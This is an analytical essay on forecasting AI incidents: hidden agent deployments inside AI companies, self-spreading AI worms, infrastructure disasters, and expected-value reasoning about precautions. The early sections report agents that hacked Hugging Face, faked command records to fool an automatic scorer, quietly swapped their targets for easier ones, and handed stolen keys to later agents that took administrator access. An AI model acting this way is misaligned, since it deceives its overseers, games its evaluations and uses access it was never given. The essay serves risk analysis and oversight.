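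The July agents had some of the necessary skills. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that more than a dozen of them had helped develop a way to run one command while the record showed another. But they didn't alter their written reasoning, and some of them announced there that they were about to do this, so a monitor that read the reasoning could have caught them. Cotra replied that they were trying to fool an automatic scorer and could have been much stealthier if they had been thinking about human investigators.

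The closest precedent came a few days later. According to 80,000 Hours, agents that had taken no part in the Hugging Face attack found keys that the earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to gain administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's computers. Cotra also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that, according to OpenAI's report, later agents finished the first group's work on replacing their hacking targets with easier ones. One group of agents can therefore pass access and plans on to the next, which would help a hidden deployment survive. However, these agents failed to stay hidden because they set off an alarm on 19 July.

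A fair question would be, "Before 2028, will AI agents run on an AI company's computers for at least seven days without the knowledge of anyone responsible for them, and will the company, its evaluators or a government agency confirm this by the end of 2028?" The extra year is necessary because nobody notices a successful deployment of this kind at first. Evaluators can test agents' ability to do this before then by trying to get them past a company's monitoring. METR did something like this at OpenAI in the autumn, and the AI blogger Zvi summed up the result in *AI #192* as "more work left to do".

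Cotra's date assumes very rapid progress, and later evidence supports that assumption. Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI.) METR estimated that AI abilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, six months would bring about 8 to 18 months of progress at the older rate. But METR's report provides little evidence about whether agents will want to hide, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

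The acceleration report also led other people to issue warnings. In *AI #194*, Zvi quotes Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, as now seeing a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". In lectures the same month, Christiano put the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). These statements don't amount to a 50% chance within a year, because he set no date for the conditional coin-flip estimate and gave no probability for the next 6 to 12 months.

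Christiano thinks the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences were that the agents did not see humans as obstacles or aim at full control. Evidence of agents doing either would be much more alarming than another break-in.

Zvi expects critics to call these forecasters discredited if 2027 passes quietly, and argues that they should lose only some credibility. He is right about forecasters who give a number. If one person says 20% and another says 1%, a quiet year favours the second by only about 1.2 to one. But Christiano's word "material" could mean 2% or 30%, so we can't learn much from a quiet year about how well he judged the risk. The 80,000 Hours forecast is even harder to grade, since it says that losing control of AI could cause a global catastrophe within "1–10 years".

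### A program that spreads by itself

The boldest forecasts of a self-spreading AI program come from an informal online discussion in 2026. One participant predicted that by the end of that year an AI agent would be copying itself across the internet, that nobody would be able to remove it, and that most people's lives would be unaffected. Another expected such an agent in about July 2027, as a worm that steals computing power from neglected machines such as university servers. A third thought there was a 30% chance that a small one already existed. These forecasts describe a completed event, but the forecasters have no public track record to show how much weight to give their predictions.

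Researchers have demonstrated parts of what these forecasts predict. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes an openly available model, running on a single powerful chip, that took over various machines in a test network. The researchers had deliberately made the machines vulnerable, and nobody was defending them. However, some of the flaws became known only after the model's training data ended, so it couldn't have remembered how to exploit them. Sabin also cites a New York Times report that researchers at the company Calif had used AI to help build a worm that could spread through WeChat accounts without anyone clicking on anything. The forecasts are about a worm that makes its own decisions, rather than one that people write with AI's help.

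The two parts of the first prediction depend on each other. A program that does little harm may survive for years because nobody bothers to remove it, but people would try hard to remove one that shuts down hospitals. A forecaster who says that nobody can remove the program should therefore state how hard people will have tried.

It would also compete with human criminals for the same poorly protected hardware. It might instead steal passwords for commercial AI services and run there, but the provider could notice and close the account.

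A workable question is whether a national cybersecurity agency will report, by 31 December 2027, that an AI program copied itself onto computers at ten or more unrelated organizations and stayed active for 30 days. The program must have chosen its own ways in and needed no commands after its release. Deliberate release by a person counts, because criminals have more reason than a laboratory to release such a program. No confirmed case seems to have come to light by early December 2026.

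### A billion-dollar infrastructure disaster

Metaculus forecasters were right to give a very low chance of such a disaster before 2025, but nobody seems to have published a current probability for this exact event. The closest is a Manifold market that, in about December 2025, gave a 61% chance that an AI system would autonomously gain access to restricted high-risk systems, such as power grid controls, by the end of 2045. If the risk is the same every year, that is just under 5% a year. Only a few people had traded in the market, so one enthusiast could have moved the price a lot.

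The market's rules are a good model for other questions. They require public evidence from an official source, an AI system that acted on its own initiative without being told to break in, and an official description of the event as a serious breach. But they concern access, and an intruder who gets into a control room's computers may do no damage.

They also leave out what looks like the most likely route to a disaster. Aguirre told Gulf News that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital, but that people could use one to attack infrastructure for ransom or political reasons. A question about the damage should cover both routes: "By 31 December 2028, will an official investigation find that an AI system's actions, ordered or not, were a main cause of an infrastructure failure that cost at least $1 billion?"

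It can still be hard to decide whether AI was a main cause of an incident, for example if a rushed fix for a flaw that AI discovered shuts down a payment network. In November 2026, Zvi's *AI #195* described another rise in cyber incidents, most of which came with assurances that they were not cyberattacks. Heavy use of AI had overloaded some systems, and others had crashed because their owners had to install security fixes in a hurry. Losses in the billions are plausible, since the insurer Parametrix estimated that the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion.

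So far the incidents have done little damage. Zvi wrote in October that people testing defences had carried out most of the important hacks, and he thought this luck would run out. 80,000 Hours reports that agents have attacked an Australian government healthcare site without causing significant damage. Defences can also change quickly. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that by 4 December the US government and several large technology companies were urging a rapid move to new encryption, after recent advances in cryptography whose details were still unclear.

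For each of the four events, a forecaster needs past cases to count and something to watch:

| Event | Past cases to count | What should change first | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm controls much of the internet | Large worms and botnets; agents' break-ins in 2026 | Number of different networks agents can hold in a simulation | Variety of software; need for computing power |
| Hidden agents in an AI company | Agents' break-ins to their own developer's systems | Share of test intrusions that monitoring misses | Monitoring of actions and written reasoning |
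| Self-spreading AI program | Earlier worms; AI worms in test networks | Size of computer needed to run a skilled hacking model | Finding hardware; removal by its owners |
| Infrastructure disaster over $1 billion | Costly outages and attacks on utilities | Intrusions into control systems; time taken to repair flaws | Isolated controls; manual backups |

### From ability to a publicly known event

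Cotra's warning is a useful example because several things must happen between the ability she predicted and an event the public hears about. Each of the five probabilities below assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so multiplying them gives the probability that all five happen. These numbers are illustrative, for the question about a hidden deployment before 2028, and nobody has measured them.

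| Link | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at some AI company become able to do it | 40% | 95% | 2.4 |
| The company gives them enough access and computing power | 50% | 95% | 1.9 |
| Some of them try | 5% | 60% | 12 |
| At least one group stays hidden for a week | 20% | 70% | 3.5 |
| The public learns of it by the end of 2028 | 30% | 80% | 2.7 |
| All five | 0.06% | 30% | about 500 |

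The two answers differ by a factor of about 500, although no single input looks absurd. Most of the disagreement is about whether agents will try. Starting from the high set, lowering the input for attempts to 5% reduces the answer from 30% to 2.5%, whereas lowering the input for ability to 40% reduces it only to 13%. The range for attempts is wide because measured rates of misbehaviour have varied widely with the model and the task. If the inputs are roughly right, two people could agree about Cotra's date and still disagree almost as much about the event.

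A reader who thinks the two sets are equally likely to be right should average their probabilities, which gives 15%, almost all of it from the high set. About 1%, which is midway between the sets in terms of ratios, would be too low.

Chains like this can also make an event look too unlikely. Ten steps with an 80% chance each multiply to 11%, so an analyst can make almost any risk look small by dividing it into more steps and forgetting that each success makes the next more likely. Suppose half of all AI companies are careless, with a 50% chance that agents try to hide and a 60% chance that they then succeed. At the careful half, both chances are 10%. Multiplying the averages, 30% and 35%, gives 10.5%, but the true average is 15.5%, because most attempts happen at the careless companies, where weaker monitoring makes success more likely.

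The last link, whether the incident becomes public, affects what we know, not the danger itself. On the high inputs, there is a 38% chance that a hidden deployment happens and a 30% chance that one happens and becomes public. Someone who accepted those inputs and had seen no such news by the end of 2028 should still think there was an 11% chance that one had happened unnoticed.

### Acting without a date

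The reasoning that could justify stopping a test run after a doubtful alert also works when nobody knows when, or whether, an event will happen. If a precaution costs C, removes a share r of the risk, and the event has probability p and would cause a loss L, it is worth buying when

C < r × p × L.

Suppose a hospital could pay $200,000 a year to train its staff to work without computers, and this would halve the cost of a $20 million outage. The training is worthwhile if the yearly chance of an outage is above 2%. At a constant 3%, the hospital would probably go more than 20 years without an outage. The money would seem wasted during that time, but paying it each year would still be the right decision. The training also helps with outages that AI didn't cause, so if ordinary failures already account for 1.5% a year, AI only has to add just over 0.5 percentage points to justify the cost.

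The same rule works when people disagree about p. Suppose AI companies could together spend $100 million to halve the chance of a hidden deployment before 2028, and such a deployment would cost $10 billion. The spending is worthwhile if the chance is above 2%. In the chain above, the chance of the event itself is 0.2% with the low inputs and 38% with the high ones. Anyone who gives the high inputs more than about a 5% chance of being right should support the spending, even if they think Cotra is probably wrong about the danger.

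Waiting for a clearer sign makes sense only if it will come early enough to act on. An AI company can begin reading its agents' records within weeks, but schools, hospitals and water systems may take years to build defences, as Gulf News reports. If they get only three months' notice, as in 2026, they will need to have started while the probability still looked low.

The rule is less helpful for losses as great as human extinction, because an enormous L can seem to justify any expense, however small p is. The decision then depends on whether evidence supports that p or someone chose it only to avoid saying zero. It also depends on what else the money could do, since other precautions may reduce the same risk more cheaply.

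When a possible loss is large but finite, the calculation can show that a precaution costs more than it saves. Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down. If the botnet he warns about has a 10% chance of causing $500 billion of damage, and a slowdown would halve that chance, the slowdown would reduce the expected damage by $25 billion. Delaying new medicines and other benefits of AI could easily cost more than that, so the case for a slowdown has to include larger dangers, as his does.

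The case for the slowdown also needs evidence that it would reduce the risk. In his November essay, Amodei argued that the danger from AI depends on how people build and govern it and is not a "fixed, random probability of disaster". But he opposed a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If one company slows down and its rivals do not, r could be close to zero, and even a correct warning would not justify that precaution.
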